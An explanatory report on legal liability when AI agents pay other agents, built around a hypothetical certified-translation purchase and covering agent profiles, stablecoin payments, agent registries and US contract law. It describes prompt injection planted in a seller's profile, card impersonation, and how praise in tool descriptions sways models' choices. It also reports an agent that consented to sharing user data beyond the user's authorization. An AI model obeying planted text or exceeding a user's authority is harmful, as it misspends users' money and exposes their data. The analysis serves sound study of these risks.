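# Liability when AI agents pay other agents on self-declared terms

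## What happens when one AI agent pays another?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone by taking actions, such as searching the web, running programs, filling in forms and, if its user has connected a card or a wallet, spending money. The seller may be an ordinary shop or another piece of software. A business can put an agent online that describes a service, quotes a price, collects the payment and delivers the work, and someone else's agent can find it and buy from it without a person on either side looking at the deal. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines such dealings by economic action rather than intelligence. This definition excludes even a very clever chatbot if it cannot create an obligation, and may include a simple script that can move money.

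When one AI agent's purchase from another goes wrong, it is often unclear who should bear the loss, partly because the buying side has little information beyond what the seller has published about itself. A seller's self-declared terms are the prices, skills, identity and refund rules that it states and nobody else has confirmed.

### One purchase, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a customer named Maya has to submit a lease to an office that does not accept documents in the lease's language. The office wants a translation by a certified translator, meaning someone with a recognized credential who signs for the accuracy of the work. Maya tells her AI agent to have the lease translated by a certified translator for at most $300.

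Maya's agent searches a directory, a list of agents and services that other software can query. It reads the profiles of several translation services, which are machine-readable descriptions published by the owners. In one profile, the owner promises certified translation for $240 and a refund for rejected work. Maya's agent chooses that service and sends it the lease. The service replies with a payment request, a short message stating the amount and where to send the money, and Maya's agent pays. A few minutes later it receives a file, which Maya passes on to the office.

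The office rejects the translation, which is the unedited output of a translation program. No certified translator has worked on it or signed it. Maya has her agent ask for the refund and gets an automatic refusal.

All of this is technically plausible. In *Google Agentic Payments Protocol + x402* (2025), the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase announced a way for agents to pay one another. One of its examples was a customer-support agent that pays a translation agent on the spot for help with a difficult request. Coinbase also mentioned a directory, x402 bazaar, where agents can find services and deal with them automatically.

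### The parties and what they could have checked

Maya is the user, the person the software acts for and whose money it spends. Her software is the buying agent, and the company that supplies it is the provider. The selling agent advertises the service and takes the payment, and the operator is the person or company that runs the selling agent. The directory brought the two agents together. A bank or card issuer may have moved the money.

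| Party | What it could have checked |
|---|---|
| User | The profile and the price, had she asked to see them before payment |
| Provider | Whether its software enforces a spending limit, and how it treats claims that nobody has confirmed |
| Buying agent | The translator's name against a professional register |
| Selling agent | Whether a translator had signed the file before it went out |
| Operator | Whether any certified translator works for the business at all |
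| Directory | The operator's identity before listing, and complaints afterwards |
| Bank or card issuer | The amount, the payee and the validity of the card or login, but normally not the profile |

Only the operator could have known the truth without investigating. Even the easiest check available to the others, searching the register, works only if the operator has published a name to search for.

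The table includes the two agents because they can do some of the checking. Neither can bear the loss, since software owns nothing and can't be sued. In Gong's account, the legal principal is still a person or an institution, but software takes the action, and there may be a long chain between them. The buying agent may depend on one company's language model, another's data and a third's wallet, or delegate part of the job to another agent. "The provider" may therefore be several businesses, each with a contract that passes responsibility to the next.

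In disputes of this kind, the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the user to deny having approved the purchase, the merchant to point to a valid order, the payment company to a valid credential, and the AI platform to the user's own settings. All of these accounts can be true at once. The firm also expects many disputes to depend on proof, because each party holds only some of the records. Maya would need to find out what exactly she typed, which limits were in force when the agent paid, why it preferred this seller, what the profile contained at that moment, and what the payment record shows. She probably has a record or a rough memory of what she typed, but the provider and the operator have most of the rest.

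### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders. When a company's purchasing manager orders paper, for example, the company owes the price. The manager has actual authority if the company told the manager to place the order. The manager has apparent authority if the company led the paper merchant to reasonably believe that the manager could place it, and the company can then owe the price of an order it never wanted.

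Engineers use "AI agent" to describe what software can do, so the term doesn't establish whether the software can legally bind anyone. Agency law is an obvious place to start, because Maya looks much like a principal and her buying agent much like a legal agent. But unlike the purchasing manager, a program cannot owe duties to its principal or pay damages for breaking them.

### Cards, transfers and stablecoins

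The means of payment is the system that moves the money, and it decides whom Maya can complain to besides the operator.

With a credit card, the issuer pays first and Maya repays it later, so she may be able to dispute the $240 before she has paid it. A debit card takes the money straight from her bank account, so she would be disputing the payment to get it back. Both kinds of card run on a network such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules allow a chargeback, which returns a card payment to the cardholder, usually at the merchant's cost. Maya complains to her issuer, the issuer reclaims the money through the merchant's bank, and the merchant may contest the claim with evidence.

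A bank transfer sends money from one account to another without using a card network, so there is no chargeback, though the bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money. A stablecoin is a digital token, recorded on a blockchain, that its issuer designs to keep the value of an ordinary currency, most often one US dollar. It moves directly from one digital wallet to another. Coinbase advertises the result to retailers as "instant, final settlement", which protects an honest seller from having a payment reversed but would make it harder for Maya to get her money back.

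Apart from the network's rules, statutes protect many customers against unauthorized payments, meaning payments that the statute doesn't treat as the customer's own. The bank or issuer bears most of the loss. It is hard to say whether a payment by Maya's own software can ever count as unauthorized, and a bank employee may have to decide before any court does. FBT Gibbons points out that payment companies sort complaints into existing categories (unauthorized, defective goods, user error) and may put early disputes over agents in the closest one.

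### Four variants of Maya's purchase

The buying agent did what Maya asked and stayed within her budget, but the operator's promise was false. On these facts, Maya has the same legal question as any deceived customer, which is what a buyer can recover from a seller who did not deliver what the advertisement promised.

Suppose the buying agent pays $340 for a certified translation, but Maya authorized at most $300. Even if the translation were flawless, there would be a dispute over whether she is bound by a payment that exceeded her instructions. The operator can argue that it had no way of knowing her limit. If she is not bound, the parties must still settle whether she can reject the whole $340 or only the extra $40.

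Alternatively, an impostor may have copied the profile of an honest translation business and put in its own payment details. The impostor made the promise to Maya, took her money and disappeared, and the honest business had no part in the deal. It is then unclear with whom, if anyone, Maya made a contract, and whether a payment to the wrong person still counts as hers. FBT Gibbons places impostor cases with classic unauthorized transactions, in which the principal never delegated the relevant power. That description fits a thief who poses as Maya's agent better than one who poses as the seller, because here her own agent sent the money, on her instruction, to an address it took to be genuine.

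The profile might instead instruct any AI system reading it to treat the certification as verified and ignore other offers. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike an ordinary false advertisement, it takes control of the agent's choice, and could do so even if every description of the service were accurate. One issue is whether a choice that the operator engineered still counts as Maya's. Another is whether the provider should have supplied an agent that ignores such instructions.

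Finally, the operator may have been honest throughout. The profile offered machine translation for $240 and, at a higher price, translation with review by a certified translator and a right to a refund. The buying agent treated the two offers as one. Maya received what the operator advertised. If the operator had no reason to notice the mistake, the dispute is mainly between her and the provider.

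In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives a larger example of the same failure. An agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorized, and every merchant delivered what the agent had ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, lists who might bear such a loss: the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent got the worse terms accepted, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company. Wagman thinks no rule yet decides among them. That would be too strong a claim about Maya's original purchase, since the law has long dealt with sellers who make false promises, but it is a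 fair worry about the misread instruction.

FBT Gibbons calls cases in this middle ground "misauthorized". The user delegated something and the software was genuine, but the result was not what the user had agreed to. The $340 payment and the misreading seem to fit this category, and perhaps the planted text does too. The label does not determine who pays, and the firm concedes that the parties will fight over which category a purchase falls into.

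### Agent payments in late 2026

Software already makes many payments to other software, most of them very small. In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for automatic stablecoin payments over the internet. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, x402 payments totaled about 1,500 by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million, according to figures from the analytics company Chainalysis reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Developers fund an agent's wallet, and the agent buys data, computing power or code checks as it works, without asking anyone to approve each purchase.

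A running total can keep rising even while volume falls. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reported in September that volume on x402 had fallen 93% during 2026, a sign that the technology was ahead of demand. A $240 translation for a private customer is also far from the typical payment on this system.

Card companies and AI companies have been more cautious with consumers. In June, Visa expected that people would at first approve most purchases by agents, Fortune (2026) reported. On November 13, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase goes through a security check, and the launch is limited to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and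 the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the user's real card, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The user keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, and the merchant still handles delivery and returns.

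Constantin reports that Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets. Fraud filters may also refuse agents' purchases even when the user approved them.

If Maya had paid through ChatGPT Wallet, she would have had a chance to stop the $340 payment, because she would have seen the total before paying. She might also have caught the misreading if the item description was clear enough. But she could not have learned from reviewing the items, the total and the card that the translator did not exist, or that an impostor had copied the seller's name.

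OpenAI expects users to let their agents make purchases without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Wagman welcomes the change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Maya's one-sentence instruction, with a task and a price limit, is an early version of this arrangement.

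## What does an agent's advertised profile prove?

An agent's profile proves very little about the service behind it. At best, a buyer can establish who published the profile and that nobody has altered it since. A common format for profiles is the Agent Card, part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Google released it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organizations now support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

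### The fields of an Agent Card

An Agent Card is a text file with labeled fields that software can read. The operator publishes it at a fixed location on its own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so a buying agent that knows the domain can fetch it directly. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the buying agent can also find cards through a directory, or its developer can store them in advance.

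Maya's translator might publish the card below. The notes in parentheses stand in for web addresses.

```json
{
  "name": "Larkfield Certified Translation",
  "description": "Certified translation of legal documents, $240. Full refund if an office rejects the work.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Larkfield Translations",
    "url": "(company website)"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
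    "url": "(where to send orders)",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {
    "extensions": [{
      "uri": "(identifier of the x402 payment extension)",
      "required": true
    }]
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "certified-translation",
    "name": "Certified translation",
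    "description": "A certified translator translates and signs each document.",
    "tags": ["translation", "certified", "legal"]
  }]
}
```

Every card must have the agent's name, a description and a version number. The interfaces specify where other software should send messages and in which technical format. The capabilities list the optional parts of the protocol that the agent supports, such as live progress updates, and any extensions to it. The input and output modes are file types. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some tags. The specification describes skills as behaviors "that the agent is likely to succeed at", which is much weaker than a guarantee.

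The provider field contains the name and website of the business behind the selling agent. In Maya's case, it would name the operator, not the company that supplied her own agent. The field is optional, as are signatures and the security schemes that tell clients how to log in, so a card can meet the standard without naming any company. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the format, has no field for the provider or for signatures.

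The standard card also has no field for a price, a professional credential or a refund rule. Larkfield put all three in free text, which a language model reads much as a person reads an advertisement.

Software can test some of the technical claims. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* recommends fetching the card, checking that it has the required fields, calling the address and trying at least one skill. If an operator falsely advertises live updates, the first request for them will reveal it. But Larkfield would pass all these tests, because its service answers, accepts a document and returns a translation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* makes the general point that a reliable agent and a confident overclaimer publish the same advertisement. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't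 pay extra for the good ones.

A directory might check agents' profiles instead, but A2A has no standard directory (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so the checks depend on each directory's owner. Amazon offers businesses a registry of agents with search and access controls, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that the registry neither verifies what the agents can do nor scores their reputation.

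### What a signature adds

To sign a card, the operator puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then computes a signature from that text with a private key, a secret number that only the operator should have. The buying agent rebuilds the same standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed $240 to $340 since the card was signed, the check fails.

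A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text, but the buyer still has to find out whose key it is. The signature can include a web address for fetching the public key, and an impostor can supply one as easily as an honest business can. An impostor could copy Larkfield's card, replace the address for orders with its own, sign the card with its own key and link to its own public key. The signature would be valid, but it wouldn't protect Maya unless her agent got Larkfield's key from a source it already trusted or noticed that the key came from the wrong domain.

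Ghumare reports that security researchers call it "shadowing" when a card imitates a trusted one and changes only the service address. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organization behind the key. The Agentic AI Foundation has described signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which seems too generous unless someone has already tied the key to a company.

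Even if the key really is Larkfield's, the card may be false. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that a correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims about capabilities, or instructions meant to influence the agent that reads it. The operator in Maya's original purchase could have signed its false promise, and the operator who planted instructions in the profile could have signed those instructions.

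Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit in oracles, which are systems that bring outside data into a blockchain program. An oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often good evidence of trustworthy data. This is a fair argument for signatures on the cards of well-known companies, but a weaker one for signatures on an unknown translator's card.

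A signature may be more useful after the purchase has gone wrong. Larkfield can replace its card at any time, and A2A lets an operator show a fuller card to clients that have logged in, so the public version may not be the one Maya's agent read. If her agent saved a signed copy, Larkfield would find it hard to deny having promised a refund, unless it argued that someone had stolen its key. Maya would still need a person or company to hold to the promise. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it.

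A signature on an agent's card helps only if someone checks it. The A2A specification recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card, but does not require it. Some software makes this easy, such as AG2, whose card signing feature lets a developer have an agent verify every card it takes in, including those from a directory or its own storage.

### Where the price and the payee's address come in

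A2A leaves payment to other protocols. In x402, the stablecoin protocol that Coinbase introduced, the seller states its terms in a payment request. When a client asks for something that costs money, the seller's server replies with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required", which gives the protocol its name. The reply lists the amount, the token the seller accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay, and it can include a short description of what is for sale. The client's wallet signs an authorization to send that amount to that address, and the seller, or a payment service working for it, submits the authorization to the blockchain.

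An extension adds this exchange to A2A. Larkfield lists the extension under capabilities in its card. Maya's agent sends the lease, and the selling agent replies that it needs something further before it can continue and attaches the payment request. Maya's agent returns the signed payment, and the selling agent continues the job.

The payment request may be the first place where the price appears as a number in a fixed field. It arrives after the card, in a separate message, so the card's signature doesn't cover it. Larkfield could advertise $240 and request $340, and neither protocol would flag the difference, so the buying agent has to compare the request with the card and with Maya's limit. Ordinary software can do this easily, especially if a signed mandate records the limit.

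The address is harder to check because it is a long string of characters with no name in it. The wallet signs for one particular address, so nobody can redirect the payment on the way. But if the address belonged to an impostor from the start, the signed payment goes to the impostor. The request also has no standard field for refund terms, so Larkfield's refund promise appears only in its card.

### Public registries of agents

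A buyer who can't rely on the operator's own claims might look for records made by other people. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for keeping such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and has been in use since January 29, 2026. It defines three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to another self-declared profile, a file in which the operator describes the agent. The registry also records the address that should receive the agent's payments, and the owner can change it only by proving control of the new wallet. Maya's agent could have compared that address with the one in the payment request. A match would have shown that the payment was going to the registered agent's wallet, but an impostor can register an agent too. Owners can also transfer an identity, and the new owner takes over the ratings the old one earned.

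In the reputation registry, customers leave a score and up to two labels for what the score measures. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a computation. These checks work better for computation than for a translator's professional signature.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people use the system on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries from launch to May 13, 2026, along with the linked files, transaction costs and related x402 payments. On all three blockchains, they found no working validation registry, which is the part of the design that would offer the strongest evidence.

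| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
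| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders, so an entry in the registry is weak evidence of a working business. A placeholder can be legitimate, since an operator may reserve an identity before launching an agent, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users.

The feedback is even less reliable. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorized operators can leave a score without showing that they bought anything, and an owner can get around the restriction by opening a new wallet. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the type of transfer that x402 payments in the stablecoin USDC require. Reviewers also use different scales, some from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. A few use the field to report an agent's revenue in dollars.

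The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which is easy to shift. An agent with two ratings that average 85 reaches 90 with one more rating of 100. Among ratings on a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one top rating to reach 90. That rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.3 cents on Base, where the median agent had received about $0.70 in the x402 payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it. Scores currently have almost no cap, so one extreme number could bring even the most-rated agent, with 1,552 entries and an average of 99.9, down to zero. Capping scores would help only a little, because one rating of 100 could still lift the median agent to 90.

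To look for coordination, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. A common source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because one exchange may fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. However, the largest groups do look automated, because they repeated the same scores and labels across many agents. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

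ERC-8004 warns about fake reviewers and expects other services to filter and weigh the feedback. It does not offer the raw average as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that such services barely exist yet and would have to work from the same poor data. They did not investigate whether anyone had lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

### How wording sways the choice

False claims would matter less if buying agents gave more weight to claims they could check. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise alone changes which tool a model picks. In each trial, a model received one request and had to choose between two tools based on their descriptions. The descriptions differed only in the part under test, such as added praise with no checkable claim. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran every trial with the descriptions in both orders,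 using two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

When a tool's description combined several kinds of praise, nano picked that tool 44 percentage points more often and mini 43 points more often. A precise, verifiable specification helped only about as much as one superlative. Order mattered even more. When the descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second.

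Neither model ever picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's selection rate from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. So Maya's agent would probably not have chosen a service for the wrong language, however well the operator described it. This reasoning does not extend to the service that falsely claimed certification, because its profile matched exactly what she wanted.

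The results are provisional until blind ratings of the phrases are complete, and larger models may read more carefully. In an earlier, exploratory test of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, all five favored the sales text, though by widely varying margins. That text was also longer and hinted at better capabilities, so the test is weaker evidence about the effect of praise alone. A warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five.

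*BiasBusters* (2025), by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tool a model chose. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the request. The two results may be compatible. *BiasBusters* looked for features that predict selection across tools with different descriptions, while Wang's main test kept the tools' functions the same, which left the models little except praise to decide by. Neither result is reassuring for Maya, who asked for a certified translator, because a false description containing those words matches her request as well as a true one does.

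Wang recommends that directories list limits in separate fields, hide sales text from the agents and shuffle the order. For tools with numerical limits, nano chose correctly 88% of the time when shown only the fields, up from 49%. Separate fields would help a buying agent compare prices. They would do less to prevent false claims of certification, since an operator can put a false "yes" in a field as easily as in a sentence.

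Each claim in Larkfield's card therefore needs its own check, and some of the evidence has to come from outside the protocols.

| Claim | What can verify it | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: "Larkfield Translations" | A signature, if the buying agent got the key from a trusted source; the security certificate of the web domain | Which person or company is legally responsible |
| Price: $240 | The amount in the payment request, compared with the card and the user's limit | Whether the service is the one that the card described |
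| Payee's address | A match with the address in an ERC-8004 identity record | Who controls the wallet |
| Skill: translates legal documents | A trial job or a review of the finished work; ratings, if they come from real customers | The quality of the next job |
| Certification: a certified translator signs | A professional register, if the operator names the translator | Whether that translator worked on this document |
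| Refund if an office rejects the work | Nothing before a buyer asks for one; a saved, signed card is evidence of the promise | Whether the operator will pay |

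## Is there a contract when no person read the terms?

There is usually a contract. In almost every US state, a statute confirms that two programs can form one even if nobody reads the terms. The statute is much less helpful when a program agrees to something its user did not want.

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by what a reasonable person would take the parties' words and conduct to mean. When Maya's agent accepted Larkfield's offer, Maya had never heard of Larkfield and the operator had never heard of her, so either could object that they had agreed to nothing. US lawmakers addressed that objection around 2000, with much simpler programs in mind.

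### Contracts between programs under UETA

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. States can make small changes, but the Maine Legislature, for example, copied the rule for two programs word for word in *Automated transaction*. UETA applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and Maya's instruction and the operator's profile would probably be enough.

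Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. An "automated transaction" is one in which no person reviews the actions of at least one side in the ordinary course of the deal. The official comments, which explain the act but do not bind courts, give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer within preset limits. Maya's agent and her purchase fit these definitions, although her agent had far more freedom than the carmaker's computer.

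Under Section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even when nobody knew what the programs were doing or checked the terms they settled on. According to the official comments, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." The parties do not need to have each other in mind. Maya intended to buy a certified translation when she instructed her agent, and the operator intended to sell translations when it put its agent online.

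Section 9 covers attribution, the rule that treats a program's act as the act of a particular person. It attributes an electronic record, such as an order or a payment request, to a person if the record was that person's act. Under the comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which the comments describe as a tool. The rule also binds sellers, so Larkfield's card and payment request count as the operator's acts, and the operator cannot disown the refund promise by blaming its software.

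Anyone who relies on a record can prove whose act it was in any way, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. A signing key or a login is therefore evidence, and the other side can rebut it with evidence of forgery.

Even when a record is attributable to someone, its effect depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. Section 14 likewise leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. UETA removes only one objection to a contract, and its drafters stressed that it is not a "general contracting statute".

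### E-SIGN and the gap in New York

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), in June 2000. Under section 7001(h), a contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act defines an electronic agent almost as UETA does, but specifies that no individual reviews the action "at the time". Maya's software can therefore be an electronic agent even though she instructed it earlier.

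A state that has adopted the 1999 version of UETA can largely apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rules, so the federal provision matters most in New York, which hasn't adopted UETA. New York's statute on electronic signatures and records doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer cites a state appellate court that treated E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts as part of New York law. The firm thinks E-SIGN could also fill the gap on electronic agents, but accepts that the issue may be less settled in New York.

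### Whose act is a surprising purchase?

E-SIGN does not define "legally attributable". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that the Senate committee behind an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing common law. The question of attribution seldom mattered while programs did exactly what someone had specified.

UETA's comments go further by treating the program as its user's tool, but they assume a program that works only within preset instructions. The drafters foresaw that programs might become able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

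Proskauer sees a weakness in the idea that intention comes from "programing and use", because the programmer and the user may want different things. The owner of a 1999 ordering system could set its rules directly, but Maya wrote only one sentence, and the provider decided how her agent would interpret it and choose among sellers. Proskauer imagines a developer who makes a shopping tool favor a partner's store even when its offers are worse for the user. The firm doubts that such a small conflict would free the user from the purchase, but expects harder disputes over larger ones.

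TinyFish describes a study in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalized advertising, because it concluded the step was required. The user had authorized only the subscription.

Some lawyers raised the problem before UETA existed. According to TinyFish, a working-group memorandum to the drafters proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts, with defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". In the variants of Maya's purchase, the $340 payment raises lack of authority, the misreading looks like a malfunction, and the planted instructions are a kind of hijacking.

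UETA's final text has no such list, but it preserves other law, including the law of mistake, and the comments allow a person to contest an electronic record by proving "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause". A user can therefore still raise many of these defenses, but has to find support for them outside the act.

A related model statute for transactions in software and digital information, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), was more explicit, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Under UCITA, an electronic agent's operations bind the person who selected it, but a court may grant relief if those operations resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake" or something similar. Consumers have a separate defense for their own errors if the system gave them no reasonable way to catch them. The rule on court relief is closer to what Maya would need, because it extends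 to mistakes in the programs' own operations.

Scholars disagree about how much a user should have to accept. According to TinyFish's summary, Ayres and Balkin argue that contract law is based on outward conduct, so people who deploy a contracting agent cannot avoid being bound by saying they didn't know what the agent was doing. *Agentic commerce*, by Gilbert + Tobin, quotes Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

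Scholz's objection seems weak in Maya's case, since she named the task, the credential and the maximum price. It's stronger when someone gives an agent a holiday budget and little else. Even then, the seller normally sees only the order, so the user's vague instruction is a poor reason to deprive it of the sale. The user may have a better complaint against the provider.

### Which terms did the agents agree on?

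Suppose Larkfield's card promises a refund, but a page on its website rules out refunds and requires arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a lawsuit. Maya's agent read the card but never opened the page. Under Section 14, the two agents could form a contract, but the section doesn't determine which of these terms the contract contains.

FBT Gibbons expects four disputes to remain even when it is clear who acted and with what authority: which terms applied, which act counted as acceptance, when it happened, and how much the agent decided for itself. Acceptance might be Maya's original instruction, her agent's order or the signed payment. Timing would matter if Larkfield changed its card between the order and the payment.

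A party that wants to enforce an online agreement must prove that the parties formed it under state law, as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *Challenging Electronic Assent*. The operator would therefore have to show that the arbitration clause became part of the deal, and Maya would have to show the same for the refund promise. FBT Gibbons advises businesses to save a timestamped copy of the terms in force at purchase.

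Maya could also argue that the website's terms were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Courts seldom accept this argument about standard online terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them. FBT Gibbons thinks this reason is weaker when an agent completed the checkout and the user never saw it. But the firm still expects courts to be reluctant, because a term does not become harsher when software accepts it.

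UETA offers a narrower protection. A sender that prevents a recipient from storing or printing an electronic record cannot enforce the record against that recipient. An operator that blocks agents from saving its terms therefore risks being unable to enforce them.

### Can a user undo an agent's mistake?

Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that section 10 of UETA lets customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, and that a contract cannot take this right away. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* makes a similar claim. If they are right, Maya could cancel the $340 purchase regardless of the provider's terms.

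The text of section 10 fits this claim badly. Stern and Greenwood apply its second paragraph to the buyer's own machine, but that paragraph covers a mistake that an individual makes while "dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The usual case is a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. If the shop's software gives no chance to catch the error, such as a confirmation screen, the customer may be able to cancel. The rule encourages sellers to build safeguards for people who deal with their machines.

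| Condition in section 10(2) | Maya's $340 purchase |
|---|---|
| An individual made the error | Her software made it, and the comments call an electronic agent's error a "system error" outside this paragraph |
| The individual was dealing with another person's electronic agent | Maya gave instructions to her own agent, which dealt with Larkfield's |
| That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error | Uncertain; a request to confirm $340 might count even if only her software saw it |
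| The individual gave prompt notice after learning of the error | Maya can do this |
| The individual took reasonable steps to return or destroy what she received, and had no benefit from it | Difficult, because the comments treat mere access to information as a benefit, and a translation is information |

The last condition would be a serious obstacle even if the others were met. Maya can delete a flawless translation, but she has already had access to it, and the office may have accepted it.

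The broader reading can be argued for. Section 9, as the comments explain it, treats the acts of Maya's agent as her own. It seems unfair to treat the $340 order as her act when Larkfield wants payment but as the software's act when she wants to correct it. And the comment about system errors may refer only to the seller's agent, since that is the electronic agent the paragraph mentions. But the same comment limits the paragraph to "human error", which is hard to reconcile with an error that only software made.

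Another possibility is to treat the buying agent as the provider's electronic agent. Maya would then have been dealing with another person's agent, which might help if she had typed $3,000 instead of $300. But section 10 would let her avoid her mistaken message to the provider, and it isn't clear that avoiding the message would also cancel the separate contract with Larkfield. It would also be odd to treat the software as the provider's agent for the error and Maya's for the purchase.

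The narrow reading therefore seems more convincing, though Stern and Greenwood are right that the law is largely untested. Proskauer is more cautious, saying only that section 10 "may be relevant" when an AI tool misunderstands a request.

The claim is more plausible if Maya approves the purchase herself and overlooks a wrong total, because she has then made a human error, perhaps while dealing with the seller's agent. However, a screen that shows her the total before she approves it gives her an opportunity to prevent the error, which defeats the claim, at least if the seller's agent provided the screen.

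Two other parts of section 10 may be more useful for purchases between agents. The first paragraph of that section covers errors by both people and machines. If the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose both agents used a protocol that required the seller to compare the price with a signed spending limit. If Larkfield skipped the comparison and charged $340, Maya would have a reasonable argument under this paragraph. She would still have to show that using the protocol amounted to agreeing on a security procedure.

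When neither rule applies, the third paragraph refers the dispute to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. Maya therefore gets less than a right to cancel, because the law of mistake has demanding conditions, which a later section covers. The parties cannot contract out of the second or third paragraph.

### The United Nations rules on unexpected actions

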